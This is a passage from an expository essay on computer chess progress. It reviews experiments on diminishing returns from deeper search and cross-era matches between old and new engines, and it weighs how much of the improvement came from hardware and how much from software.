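Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, were far more optimistic. In the same year, they projected that a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, following some lines beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Its successor, Deep Thought II, was rated near 2700 at 11 plies on a chart by Hans Moravec that Regan describes. Gaining the other 700 or so points in three or four more plies would require about 175 to 233 points per ply. Hsu's projection thus roughly extended the rate that Thompson had measured with Belle at much shallower depths.

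Deep Blue, which Hsu's team later built at IBM, gives a rough test of both forecasts. On Moravec's chart it searched 13 plies. At that depth, continuing the line from Deep Thought II would give it a rating between about 3050 and 3170. Regan estimated its strength by comparing its moves with those of a later engine, and got 2915 for the 1996 match with Kasparov and 2850 for the 1997 match, each with an error margin of about 200 points. Moravec's own figure was 2700 to 2750. So Deep Blue probably fell short of the line, even allowing for its never reaching 14 plies, though the top of Regan's range for 1996 just overlaps the bottom of the projection.

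Regan concludes that Deep Blue fell between the two projections. Hsu correctly predicted that a machine built around very deep search could reach the top, but he wrongly expected the early gains per ply to continue unchanged. Berliner was right that such projections ran too high, but the "foreseeable time" turned out to be the seven years until Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Berliner's prediction was also conditional on knowledge staying at its 1990 level, but knowledge improved. Better scoring of positions was part of the long rise that Moravec traced, and Regan notes that Deep Blue's evaluation function gave weight to tempo, the ability to make threats while improving one's position. Deep Blue used this added knowledge, so its results don't show how far search alone would have gone. The prediction failed as a guide to when machines would reach the top because it held knowledge fixed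 while people were working to improve it.

### Too few games to settle it

Other researchers repeated the self-play experiment with their own programs during the following years. Heinz collected the results.

| Year | Program | Games per match | Total games | Average Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 100 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 300 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | 32 to 1,367 | 6,882 | 156 per doubling |
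| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 1,056, with Lotech | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech | 16 | 1,056, with Hitech | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 50 | 450 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 120 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | 480 | about 200 per ply |

The evidence on diminishing returns was mixed. TechMate, which two experimenters named Szabo ran on a pair of Atari home computers, gained slightly less from each doubling at long thinking times, but those matches were the slowest to play and so had the fewest games. Zugzwang ran on a parallel computer, and its author, Peter Mysliwietz, doubled its search speed nine times by adding processors without seeing the gains shrink. For The Turk, the deeper version's score rose from six plies onwards. But with 80 games and a score around 75%, the 95% margin of error is nearly ten percentage points either way, so the true trend could have been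 up, down or flat.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the experiment with The Turk in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997). In Othello and checkers, extra plies brought smaller and smaller benefits, but in chess a program searching one ply deeper kept scoring roughly 80% against the shallower version. They thought returns diminished in chess too, but that the effect was hidden because chess programs still made so many errors at depths up to nine plies that the deeper version always had plenty to exploit. Heinz adds that they also blamed the unusual length of self-play games.

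The length of a chess game could hide a decline in the benefit of deeper search. As a made-up example, suppose the deeper version has a 5% chance on each move of seeing something decisive that its opponent misses. Over 60 moves, it will do so at least once in 95% of games. If the chance per move falls to 2.5%, the figure is still 78%. Halving the benefit of the extra ply would therefore lower the match score by much less than half.

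Heinz found the argument interesting but did not think that the evidence would survive a strict statistical test. In February 1999, in the newsgroup thread already mentioned, Henri Arsenault proposed matches between versions of a program whose search depths differed by one ply, without realising that Thompson had done this in 1982. Arsenault guessed that 9 games per match might give 90% confidence and 16 games 95%. Heinz replied that it would take at least 500 to 1,000, depending on the scores. According to the review of earlier work that Heinz pasted into the thread, measuring a rating difference of 70 points takes about 500 games, and measuring one of 40 to 50 points takes about 1,000.

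Arsenault had suggested using the commercial program Fritz but found that it could not play such matches at fixed depths. Within a year, its publisher, ChessBase, added the feature at Heinz's request.

### Fritz 6 and the first clear result

To check the set-up, Heinz first had two identical copies of Fritz 6 play 2,500 games at eight plies, with one copy always taking White. White scored 51.4%, so the opening book favoured neither side by much. In the matches between different depths, the versions played each opening twice with colours reversed, and Heinz switched off learning and endgame databases so that only depth would differ.

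The first results, which appeared in May 2000, covered seven matches, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven, with between 1,050 and 3,000 games in each. The deeper version's advantage was larger in the first two matches than in any match from nine plies against eight upwards, with 95% confidence. Diminishing returns in chess self-play thus became statistically clear 18 years after Thompson's first experiment.

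The shorter matches did not establish how the value of an extra ply declined with depth. Heinz could not rule out that it stayed constant up to eight plies and then dropped to a lower constant. Heinz therefore extended every match to 3,000 games, and Haworth (2002) reprints the final scores in *Self-play*. The last column of the table below divides wins by losses.

| Depths | Deeper side's score | Elo gain | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins per loss |
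|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | 159 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | 169 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 5.6 |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | 137 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 4.4 |
| 9 against 8 | 68.4% | 134 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 4.3 |
| 10 against 9 | 65.9% | 115 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 4.2 |
| 11 against 10 | 62.9% | 92 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 3.2 |
| 12 against 11 | 61.8% | 84 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 3.0 |

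The gain from searching one ply deeper peaked in the second match, then fell by half over the next five plies. The decline was uneven, with the seventh ply adding slightly more than the sixth and the ninth adding almost the same as the eighth.

Haworth showed that the evidence was stronger than Heinz had calculated. Heinz's formula treats a draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates how much scores vary by chance. If s is the average score per game and d is the share of games drawn, the variance per game is s(1 − s) − d/4 rather than s(1 − s). This correction cuts the standard error by about a third in the match between twelve and eleven plies. Heinz had also compared matches by checking whether their error ranges overlapped, which is a stricter test than calculating the error of the difference. With both corrections, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the deeper side's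 score declined across every second match (6, 8, 10 and 12 plies, or 7, 9 and 11). Some declines between neighbouring matches remained uncertain. For example, Haworth was just under 90% confident that the twelfth ply was worth less than the eleventh.

The deeper side lost about one game in nine at every depth, and most of the decline in its rating gain came from wins turning into draws, which compress Elo gaps. Between six and ten plies the gain fell from 159 points to 115, but the deeper side still won 4.2 games for every loss. That ratio dropped only in the last two matches, to about 3, which is too large a drop to be chance with this many games. So the Elo figures probably make the decline in the deeper side's advantage look earlier and steeper than it was.

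Heinz had also tested only one program, Fritz, and Haworth left open how much the results depended on it. He also left open whether the deeper side's score would eventually approach 50%, meaning that extra plies stop helping, or settle above 50%, in which case every additional ply could still help.

### Counting changes of mind

Playing thousands of games at large depths was slow, so some researchers used a faster method that Newborn had introduced in 1985. They gave a program a set of positions, let it search each one ply by ply, and recorded how often its chosen move changed. They assumed that a move found at a greater depth is usually better than the one it replaces, so deeper search would stop improving play once the chosen move stopped changing.

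Newborn first tested how often searching one ply deeper changes a program's choice of move, using Belle on 447 positions, up to 11 plies. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions to 14 plies. Between 9 and 14 plies, Crafty still switched to a new move in about 15% to 17% of positions at each step, with hardly any decline. Heinz (1999) repeated the test with another program, DarkThought, and got a similar result, an average of 16% at depths of 11 to 14 plies. Between 30% and 50% of the new choices were moves that the program had not preferred at any earlier depth.

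This seemed to contradict the idea of diminishing returns, but the samples were small here as well. After removing duplicates, Heinz had 343 positions (*Experimental Results*). At a rate of 16%, that gives about 55 changes per ply and a standard error of two percentage points, so noise could easily hide a decline of half a point per ply. One subset of 130 positions did show a long decline for DarkThought, from 38% at two plies to 22% at eight and 13% at fourteen (*Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*). But the last figure is based on 17 changes, compared with 20 at eleven plies.

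Some of the changes also mattered little, because a program choosing between two moves with nearly equal scores may prefer one at even depths and the other at odd depths, and every switch counts as a new best move. In *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, Crafty changed its choice in 21 of 106 positions at the fourteenth ply, and in 8 of those it went back to the move it had preferred two plies earlier. A steady rate of changes is therefore weak evidence that each extra ply improves play by the same amount.

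Larger samples resolved the apparent contradiction. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to a depth of 20 plies and also searched 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. With that many positions, a 15% rate of new best moves has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The chance of finding a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

An exponential decline never reaches zero. If the chance of a new best move were 15% at ten plies and shrank by a tenth with each further ply, it would still be about 5% at twenty. A program would keep finding better moves, only less often, and deeper search would not stop helping at any particular depth.

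### Plies, doublings and better evaluation

The apparent size of the decline depends partly on whether added depth is counted in plies or as a percentage. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* quotes an objection to comparing the gain from five to six plies with the gain from eleven to twelve, since the extra ply makes the first search 20% deeper and the second only 9% deeper. On this view, the fair comparison for five to six plies is ten to twelve. The last two gains in the Fritz experiment add up to about 176 Elo points for ten to twelve plies, more than the 159 for five to six, so this comparison shows no sign of diminishing returns.

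For forecasting from hardware, though, plies are a better measure of added depth than percentages, because each doubling of compute adds a steady number of plies. A forecaster in 2000 who wanted to predict how much Fritz would improve on faster computers needed to know the gain in strength from each extra ply, which was falling.

Programs differ in how many doublings an extra ply requires. At Belle's multiplier of 5.5, a gain of 217 points per ply is 88 points per doubling. The engine author Ed Schröder, who ran similar experiments with ProDeo, put that program's multiplier at about 2, so each extra ply requires about one doubling. If Fritz 6 had a multiplier of 3, its last measured gain of 84 points per ply would be 53 per doubling, and with a multiplier of 2 it would be 84. Comparing Belle's 217 points per ply with Fritz's 84 therefore exaggerates how far returns had fallen, because an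 extra ply had come to require much less additional computation.

The returns from deeper search also depend on how well the program evaluates positions. Guid and Bratko (2007) analysed more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns varied with the quality of the evaluation function and how far one side was ahead, and to some extent with the phase of the game and the material left on the board. A curve measured on one engine is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much a successor with better evaluation will gain from deeper search.

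The same dependence affects Ferreira's 2013 work, in which he studied search depth and playing strength to ask how deep a grandmaster thinks. Any answer in plies depends on the engine used to set the scale, because an engine with a better evaluation function could reach the same rating at a smaller depth.

A recent experiment comes close to the situation Berliner had in mind, with knowledge frozen and only search increasing. In July 2026 Louay Alsakka posted results from a small neural network with fixed parameters, paired with a tree search that simulated more and more lines of play before each move. Without search, the network rated 2448 against a ladder of Stockfish opponents. It reached 2734 with 800 simulations per move and 2967 with 12,800. Each of the four doublings between those last two settings added about 55 points, with no sign of levelling off. This is one person's project with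 one small network, and its highest rating is well below that of the best engines. Over that range, though, the program kept improving with more search and no additional chess knowledge.

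## Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

The self-play experiments kept the program fixed and varied its search. Over the decades, both programs and machines changed. To separate their effects, people have staged cross-era matches, giving an old engine a modern computer or limiting a modern engine to the compute an old computer could have supplied. The results matter for forecasting a plateau because if nearly all of the rise in ratings came from hardware, it should have faded once processors stopped improving so quickly, but if much of it came from software, it could have continued.

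### Why one match is not enough

In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano 2021) attributes progress to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation produces the scale-dependent gains, so the result of a match between engines from different eras depends on how much compute they get.

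*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a comparison from the theory of algorithms. Suppose one method needs N² steps to solve a problem of size N, and another needs 1,000 × N. For a problem of size 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second 100,000. For a problem of size 100,000, the first takes 10 billion steps and the second 100 million. The second method is a hundredfold improvement for someone whose computer can handle the larger problem, but someone with a small computer would be right to ignore it.

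Pruning has a similar effect in chess. If each extra ply triples the work of an old engine but only doubles the work of a new one, the new engine needs about 58 times less compute to search ten plies and about 3,300 times less to search twenty. The new engine's advantage therefore grows with the speed of the machine. This calculation treats a ply as equally valuable to both engines, which favors the one that prunes more.

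Christiano therefore proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the test is how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the test is how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. The new engine might win the first match with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute in the second. The first figure measures improvement at the job the old engine was designed for, and probably understates it, since few people still tune engines for slow computers. The second figure also includes the benefit the new engine gets from being adapted to modern hardware.

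Christiano also asked for several controls. The new engine should get no more memory than the old machine had. It should not use opening books or endgame tables that took large computers to produce. A third engine should serve as a reference, in case some peculiarity of the two engines distorts the results of their games against each other.

### Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 1990s PC

A participant in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* suggested running modern programs with the speed and memory of old machines, and expected them to be hundreds of points weaker. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did something close to this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough.

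Hippke ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of itself and older engines. He controlled Stockfish's speed by limiting how many positions it could search, then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a processor, and each processor to a year. At modern speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, the same as Kasparov's, at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a chip from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

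In 2021 Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using published sources and direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old machines. He gives his earlier result for a typical 1997 PC, a 300 MHz Pentium II, as a rating of about 3000. The new measurements changed the estimate of when a PC running Stockfish could first have played at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. PC programs reached that level in about 2006, so with better software PCs could have reached it about ten years earlier, compared with about 15 in the earlier graph.

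These dates are rough. Hippke estimates that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few before 2000, and he gave Stockfish the same memory throughout, which is unrealistic for very old machines. The dates also depend on thinking time. Hippke lists Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. At three minutes a move, it would search 1.1 million positions, which corresponds in his table to a rating of about 3205, well above Kasparov's.

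The comparison with "Kasparov's level" is also uncertain, because Hippke anchored the 2021 ratings to CCRL, which has no link to human play. A slowed-down Stockfish rated 2850 might have played better or worse than that against a grandmaster. These doubts don't change the finding that Stockfish 8 needed far less hardware than the engines of the 1990s to play at a given level. Hippke estimated the reduction at two to three orders of magnitude in the original test.

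### From 300 points per doubling to 30

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke built the ladder of slower versions by repeatedly playing Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the time. The results of the 12 steps vary erratically, especially at low compute, even though Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the last six. Averaging the steps in groups of four makes the results clearer.

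| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke summed up the curve as roughly 300 points per doubling of compute at the very low end, 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. On this evidence, returns to compute diminish sharply. The first four doublings in the table added nine times as many points as the last four.

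Christiano wondered whether the decline came from chess itself or from where programmers had put their effort. Hippke replied that developers test most changes in very fast games, about 30 seconds long for Stockfish, because they need thousands of games per change, while the best-known competitions use much longer games. Programmers therefore have a reason to tune engines only for a few million positions per move or more. Poor tuning at low compute might exaggerate the steep part of the curve. At high compute, draws narrow the rating gaps, which makes the flat part look flatter.

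The curve also differs between engines. A similar experiment with Houdini 3, from 2013, found that the gain stayed above 70 points per doubling until about four million positions per move, compared with about one million for Stockfish 8. Hippke found that Lc0, the neural-network engine, lost more strength than Stockfish 8 when he slowed it down, and needed about twice as much compute to reach a rating of 3000. Lc0's design would have helped less in 1997 than modern rating lists suggest, and a machine from that time might not have had enough memory to run it.

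### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

The other half of Christiano's design, an old engine on a new machine, was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) wanted to use the 1997 version of Fritz, but no version before 2001 could communicate with modern match software. He instead ran Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, overnight against a then-current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

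Because Stockfish won every game, the match gives only a lower limit on the gap. If Rebel drew three games in a thousand on average, it would have had a 95% chance of drawing at least one, so the gap was probably more than 1,100 Elo points. Hippke used no opening books, so some of the games may have been near-repeats, which would weaken this estimate. Measuring the gap properly would have taken many more games or a large time handicap for Stockfish.

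Hippke chose a shorter interval, from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021. He compared good desktop processors from those two years that cost under $1,000. Stockfish searched 10 million positions a second on the older processor and 78 million on the newer one, so the hardware gain was about eightfold, or three doublings. In fast games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. With eight times as much, it gained 189 Elo points.

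The measured size of the whole gap depended on the opponents. In the Stockfish team's tests, where each new version plays earlier ones, Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3. On CCRL's list, where both play many other engines, it was 379 points ahead. Self-play inflates the gap because successive versions of an engine share many blind spots, so an improvement that lets the new one search slightly deeper helps more against its predecessors than against other engines. The two sets of tests may also have used different openings and time limits, so self-play inflation may not account for all of the 252-point difference.

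Hippke's match results fit the smaller figure better. If the first three doublings of compute recovered 189 points, each was worth 63. Five doublings closed the full gap, so the last two must have recovered the rest. They were worth 95 points each if the gap was 379, but would have been worth 221 each if it was 631. That is more than three times as much as each of the first three, whereas diminishing returns would make later doublings worth less.

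From these results Hippke concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress. But the same data support several answers:

| Calculation | Hardware's share |
|---|---|
| 189 points out of the self-play gap of 631 | 30% |
| 189 points out of the CCRL gap of 379 | 50% |
| 3 doublings from hardware out of 8 in total (3 hardware, 5 software) | 37.5% |
| 189 points out of 189 + 379 | 33% |
| 189 points out of 189 + 631 | 23% |

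Hippke's two tests, shown in the first two rows, compared the versions on equal hardware, so the gaps of 631 and 379 are due to software alone. This is a flaw, because someone who went from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 PC to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 PC would have gained from the hardware too. The last two rows correct for this. The third row avoids ratings by converting the software gain into compute, and is probably the most reliable because self-play inflation affects it less. The software gain is larger in nearly every row, but the experiment covers only one engine, eight years and very fast games.

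### A phone against a desktop

The most widely read cross-era match tested a claim by two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, that engines had made no progress in ten years except through faster computers. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran the latest version of Komodo on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a desktop with a four-core Intel i7. Komodo took about 50 times as long to reach a depth of 20 plies on the phone as on the desktop. Each engine played three openings with each colour, at 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. Komodo won four games and drew two.

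The match had only six games because Silver entered every move by hand. A score of 5–1 corresponds to a lead of 280 points, but a true lead of 100 would fit almost as well. The match is still strong evidence against the grandmaster's claim. At 70 points per doubling, a fiftyfold handicap is worth about 395 points, so if software had not improved since 2006, Komodo should have scored about half a point out of six.

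One reader objected that phones were only 8 to 10 times slower than desktops, though another had measured a factor of 41 when running a chess engine on similar devices. Others doubted that a 2006 program could make good use of a 2014 processor. That is a fair point, since Silver measured the speed difference with Komodo, and Shredder may have gained less from the desktop. But even if the true handicap was only eightfold, an unimproved program should have scored about one and a half points out of six.

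*Some fun with Komodo 8* (Laskos, 2014) looked at where the improvement came from by comparing Komodo 8 with Shredder 6, a leading engine of 2002. When both searched exactly ten plies, they were about equal: Komodo won 37 games, lost 41 and drew 22. But Komodo examined an average of 64,000 positions to reach that depth, while Shredder examined 2.3 million. Shredder also took about twice as long per position, so it needed around 80 times as much computing time to play equally well. With an equal time limit of one minute a game, Komodo won 99 games and drew one, a lead of about 920 points.

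These two results are consistent only if the software gain grew with compute. A factor of 80 is 6.3 doublings, which at 70 points each would be worth about 440 points. That is less than half of Komodo's lead in the timed games, where it searched beyond ten plies on average. A larger gain per doubling in such fast games could explain part of the difference. Komodo's heavier pruning probably explains much of the rest, since it saved more work the deeper the engine searched.

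### A thousandfold handicap

Two further comparisons show how much the chosen standard of play matters. In the first, Christiano used graphs that Hippke had made for Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship, and Stockfish 8. He chose an engine without a neural network so that compute spent on training would not count as better software. Christiano concluded that with modern software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than Fritz. Modern hardware would have made the necessary compute far more than 1,000 times cheaper. Software therefore contributed about 5.6 doublings and hardware at least ten.

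In the second comparison, Roman Zhukov played Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, against a Stockfish build from April 2020, shortly before the switch to NNUE (*Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, 2020). Both engines used one core of the same processor, but Fruit had far more time. It took an average of 157 seconds per move, while Stockfish took a tenth of a second. Over a whole game, Fruit used about 1,100 times as much time. Stockfish still won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo points.

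Software progress cut the computation needed by a factor of 50 over 21 years in one comparison, and by more than 1,000 over 15 years in the other. Stockfish improved by about 150 points between version 8 and the 2020 build, according to Hippke, but that is equivalent to only a few doublings of computing power. The standard of play explains more of the difference. Fruit searched about 275 million positions per move, while a typical 1995 PC would have searched under four million in three minutes at Crafty's speed. Stockfish therefore had to match a far deeper search in Zhukov's match than in Christiano's comparison, and the computation it saves grows with depth.

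Christiano described the same effect from the other direction. Software looks several times less important than hardware if the goal is to play at the 1995 level, but far more important if the goal is the 2015 level, because practically no amount of compute would lift the old programs that high. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same pattern in image recognition. Estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a fixed accuracy ranged from 7.7 months for an easy target to less than one month for a hard one.

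People were still arguing about Zhukov's match five years later, in *The future of computer chess* (2025). Christopher Whittington, a veteran programmer, objected that software was getting credit for progress that only larger memories and faster processors had made possible. A poster called syzygy replied that single-core speed had risen less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020, and that an ordinary PC of 2005 had plenty of memory for Stockfish. Zhukov's settings support the point about memory, because Stockfish had 8 MB for storing positions it had already analysed, while Fruit had 256 MB.

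Whittington's point applies more strongly to development. Syzygy agreed that hardware had enabled the software improvements, partly by letting programmers test each change in huge numbers of fast games. A cross-era match accounts only for the compute an engine uses to choose its moves, so everything learned from those test games counts as software progress. If computers had stopped improving in 2005, Stockfish 11 would have run well enough on them, but its developers might have taken much longer to create it.

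### Hyatt's two-to-one estimate

In 2010 a similar dispute led Robert Hyatt to measure both kinds of progress in Crafty. *Final results* (2010), which Hyatt posted as bob, compares version 10.18, from 1995, with version 23.4, the current version at the time. Each played 30,000 games per run against the same opponents on the same hardware, and the newer version was 360 points stronger.

For the hardware gain, Hyatt started from Crafty's speed on a 90 MHz Pentium, about 20,000 positions a second. On a six-core i7, version 10.18 searched about 30 million. Six cores do not make an engine six times as strong a searcher, because they duplicate some of each other's work, so Hyatt used a rule from his own tests:

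speedup = 1 + 0.7 × (number of cores − 1)

For six cores this gives 4.5, which reduces the 30 million to an effective 22.5 million. The hardware gain was therefore a little over 1,000 times, or ten doublings. To measure the value of a doubling, Hyatt halved the old version's thinking time twice. The first halving lowered its rating by 76 points and the second by another 88. At an average of about 80 points each, ten doublings add 800 points, roughly twice the gain from software.

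Hyatt said he did not particularly trust either the 360 or the 800, but was fairly sure of their ratio. The ratio was less certain than he suggested. While the tests were still running, Don had used the interim results to reach the opposite conclusion in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more* (2010). He added 300 points to the software gain because Crafty, which had been among the best programs in 1995, had since fallen about that far behind the leader, Rybka. He also valued a doubling of computer speed at 60 points. On these assumptions, software had gained 677 points, which would take a computer about 2,500 times faster to match. Hyatt's highest estimate of the hardware gain was 1,500 times.

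With Hyatt's final figures and ten doublings, hardware's share changes as follows:

| | Crafty's own software gain (360) | Gain of the best programs (660) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points per doubling | 69% | 55% |
| 60 points per doubling | 63% | 48% |

Neither Hyatt nor Don made an obvious mistake. Hyatt carefully answered the question for one program. Don asked about computer chess as a whole, a more useful question for a forecaster, but he had to rely on rating lists for the size of Rybka's lead. Hyatt thought that the lead might be closer to 200 points without opening books, and that Rybka might simply be better suited to modern processors.

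They also disagreed about which machines to compare. Don thought it unfair to use a cheap Pentium for 1995 when faster machines were available. Hyatt replied that almost everyone in computer chess had used an Intel PC then and still did. He added that if expensive machines counted, he could choose a Cray T932 supercomputer and find no hardware progress. Even on PCs, the gain depended on the program. Don had measured a speedup of about 100 times for Rebel on a single processor, or 800 times at best with eight. Crafty gained more, partly because it handled its board in 64-bit chunks, which suited newer processors.

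### Which change comes first

Suppose that we could avoid all these difficulties and rate both engines on both machines exactly. The split would still not be unique. Here is a made-up example:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2900 |
| New program | 2800 | 3500 |

The total gain is 1,100 points. If the machine is upgraded first, it adds 500 points and the new program then adds 600, so hardware's share is 45%. If the program is upgraded first, it adds 400 points and the new machine then adds 700, so hardware's share is 64%. The shares differ because 200 of the points, the scale-dependent gain, appear only when both have changed, and are therefore counted as part of the second upgrade.

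In real ratings, a new program and a faster machine can also add less together than the sum of their separate gains. If the new program already draws nearly all its games on the old machine, a faster machine can add little to its rating, and whichever change comes first is credited with more of the total gain.

One solution is to work out each factor's gain in every possible order and take the average, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In the example, hardware gets the average of 500 and 700, which is 600 points, or 55%. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for image recognition, with three factors (compute, data and algorithms) and therefore six orders. They found algorithms about as important as compute overall, but algorithms' share ranged from 25% to 71% depending on which two models they compared. Averaging makes the calculation consistent, but a forecaster can't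 use the result to work out what would happen if only one factor kept improving.

They also cite Tom Adamczewski's 2022 chess study, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*, which found hardware roughly twice as important as software, matching Hyatt's ratio. Researchers have run similar cross-era tests in other fields. For linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, Koch and colleagues found that hardware had become about 20 times faster and the algorithms about nine times faster. For problems in which some variables had to be whole numbers, the algorithms had improved about fiftyfold. A similar test of programs that solve logic puzzles found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

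Hardware's share of the progress depends on the period measured as much as on the method. Uski (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, reported an estimate by the Stockfish maintainer Joost VandeVondele that top processors had become about ten times faster since Stockfish 2 came out around the end of 2010, and that software improvements were worth another factor of 400. Measured in doublings, hardware's share was 28%. The estimate implies a little over three hardware doublings in about 11 years, compared with Hyatt's ten in 15.

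A forecaster in 2010 who foresaw that slowdown could have reasonably argued from Hyatt's figures that a plateau was coming. Crafty's software had gained only 24 points a year, and most of the rest of its progress was about to end. But from 2013 to 2021 Stockfish gained about 47 points a year on CCRL, whose ratings exclude gains from faster processors. In Don's version of the same data, which includes Rybka's lead, software added about 45 points a year before 2010. That figure would have produced a much better forecast.

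## Statistical estimates of what compute and research effort bought

Each cross-era match compared only a few programs. Three studies instead applied arithmetic or statistics to existing records of many programs, or many versions of one program, to estimate what compute and research effort had contributed. This avoids playing thousands of games, but hardware and software improved over the same years, and their effects are hard to separate without an experiment.

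### Subtracting the hardware

The simplest method is to subtract an estimate of hardware's contribution from the overall improvement and attribute the rest to software. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) does this. Grace would have preferred to measure the work that went into the software, but the rate at which computers improve is better known. Even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders rarely know how many hours that person spent on it or how many ideas came from other people.

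Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The estimates of hardware's contribution were "very noisy", but consistent with about half of that gain.

In a 1991 book that Grace used as a source, David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one ply deeper, and that each ply adds about 200 points. As a check, they showed that the best programs of 1978 to 1989 had gained about 200 points for every ply that faster hardware added. But this would mean that better software contributed nothing, which Grace found implausible. Software clearly mattered later. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was over 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

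Grace also tried to break down the 120 points that the average program gained when SSDF changed computers in 2008. The new machines had processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Judging from CCRL's ratings of Rybka, each doubling of cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubling in processor speed, and possibly nothing. People on chess forums quoted 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the cores. With 30 points for the 64-bit system, those figures add up to 170 points, which is not very close to the actual 120, though Grace considered them close to this breakdown.

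Small differences like these matter a great deal when software's contribution is estimated by subtracting hardware's from the total. Suppose ratings rise by 50 points a year and computers double in speed every two years. If a doubling is worth 30 points, hardware supplies 30% of the progress. At 60 points it supplies 60%, and at Levy and Newborn's rate, about 77 points, it supplies 77%. "About half" is a reasonable guess within that range. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats, "with low confidence", Grace's wider finding that software gains across six fields were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains.

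In *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, Ege Erdil also attributed about half of the improvement from Deep Blue to 2015 to software. Erdil compared Stockfish 8's rating of about 3000 on a 1997 PC with about 2500 for the software of the time, a gain of 500 points. Hippke's rating for the same engine on modern hardware was 3400, so hardware added another 400. The split could be different if the hardware were upgraded first.

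Grace's report also contains a plateau that turned out to be false. The ratings seemed to show decades of steady progress, a large jump in 2008 and then no further progress. People in computer chess said that open-source engines had brought a burst of improvement, but Grace could find no recent progress to attribute to them. The rating lists were unreliable in those years. CEGT's top engines all dropped about 200 points at the start of 2012, probably because the testers had changed their methods. Over the next eight years Stockfish, one of those open-source engines, gained 379 points on CCRL.

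### Did hardware drive the software?

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a blog post about a draft of Grace's report, the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and software had improved at such similar rates in so many fields. One possible reason is that programmers always have plenty of ideas but need faster computers to try them out. Another is that they already know of methods that are better only on bigger machines, as with scale-dependent gains in chess. Either way, subtraction has the same weakness as the cross-era matches, because it counts gains that depended on better hardware as software gains.

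Hanson predicted from this that algorithms that run one step after another would start to improve more slowly than parallel ones, because single processors were no longer speeding up as quickly while parallel hardware was still improving. Chess is not a clear test of this prediction. Searching a game tree is hard to divide among processors, yet Stockfish's software kept improving rapidly after 2013. However, its developers test changes on many volunteers' computers at once, so their research benefits from parallel hardware even if a single search does not.

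### Thompson's line through sixty years of programs

Thompson and colleagues estimated the effect of compute with a regression. They collected data on programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against humans for the years before 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They measured compute as the number of positions a program searched per second. For 31 programs, the best-fitting line was:

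rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

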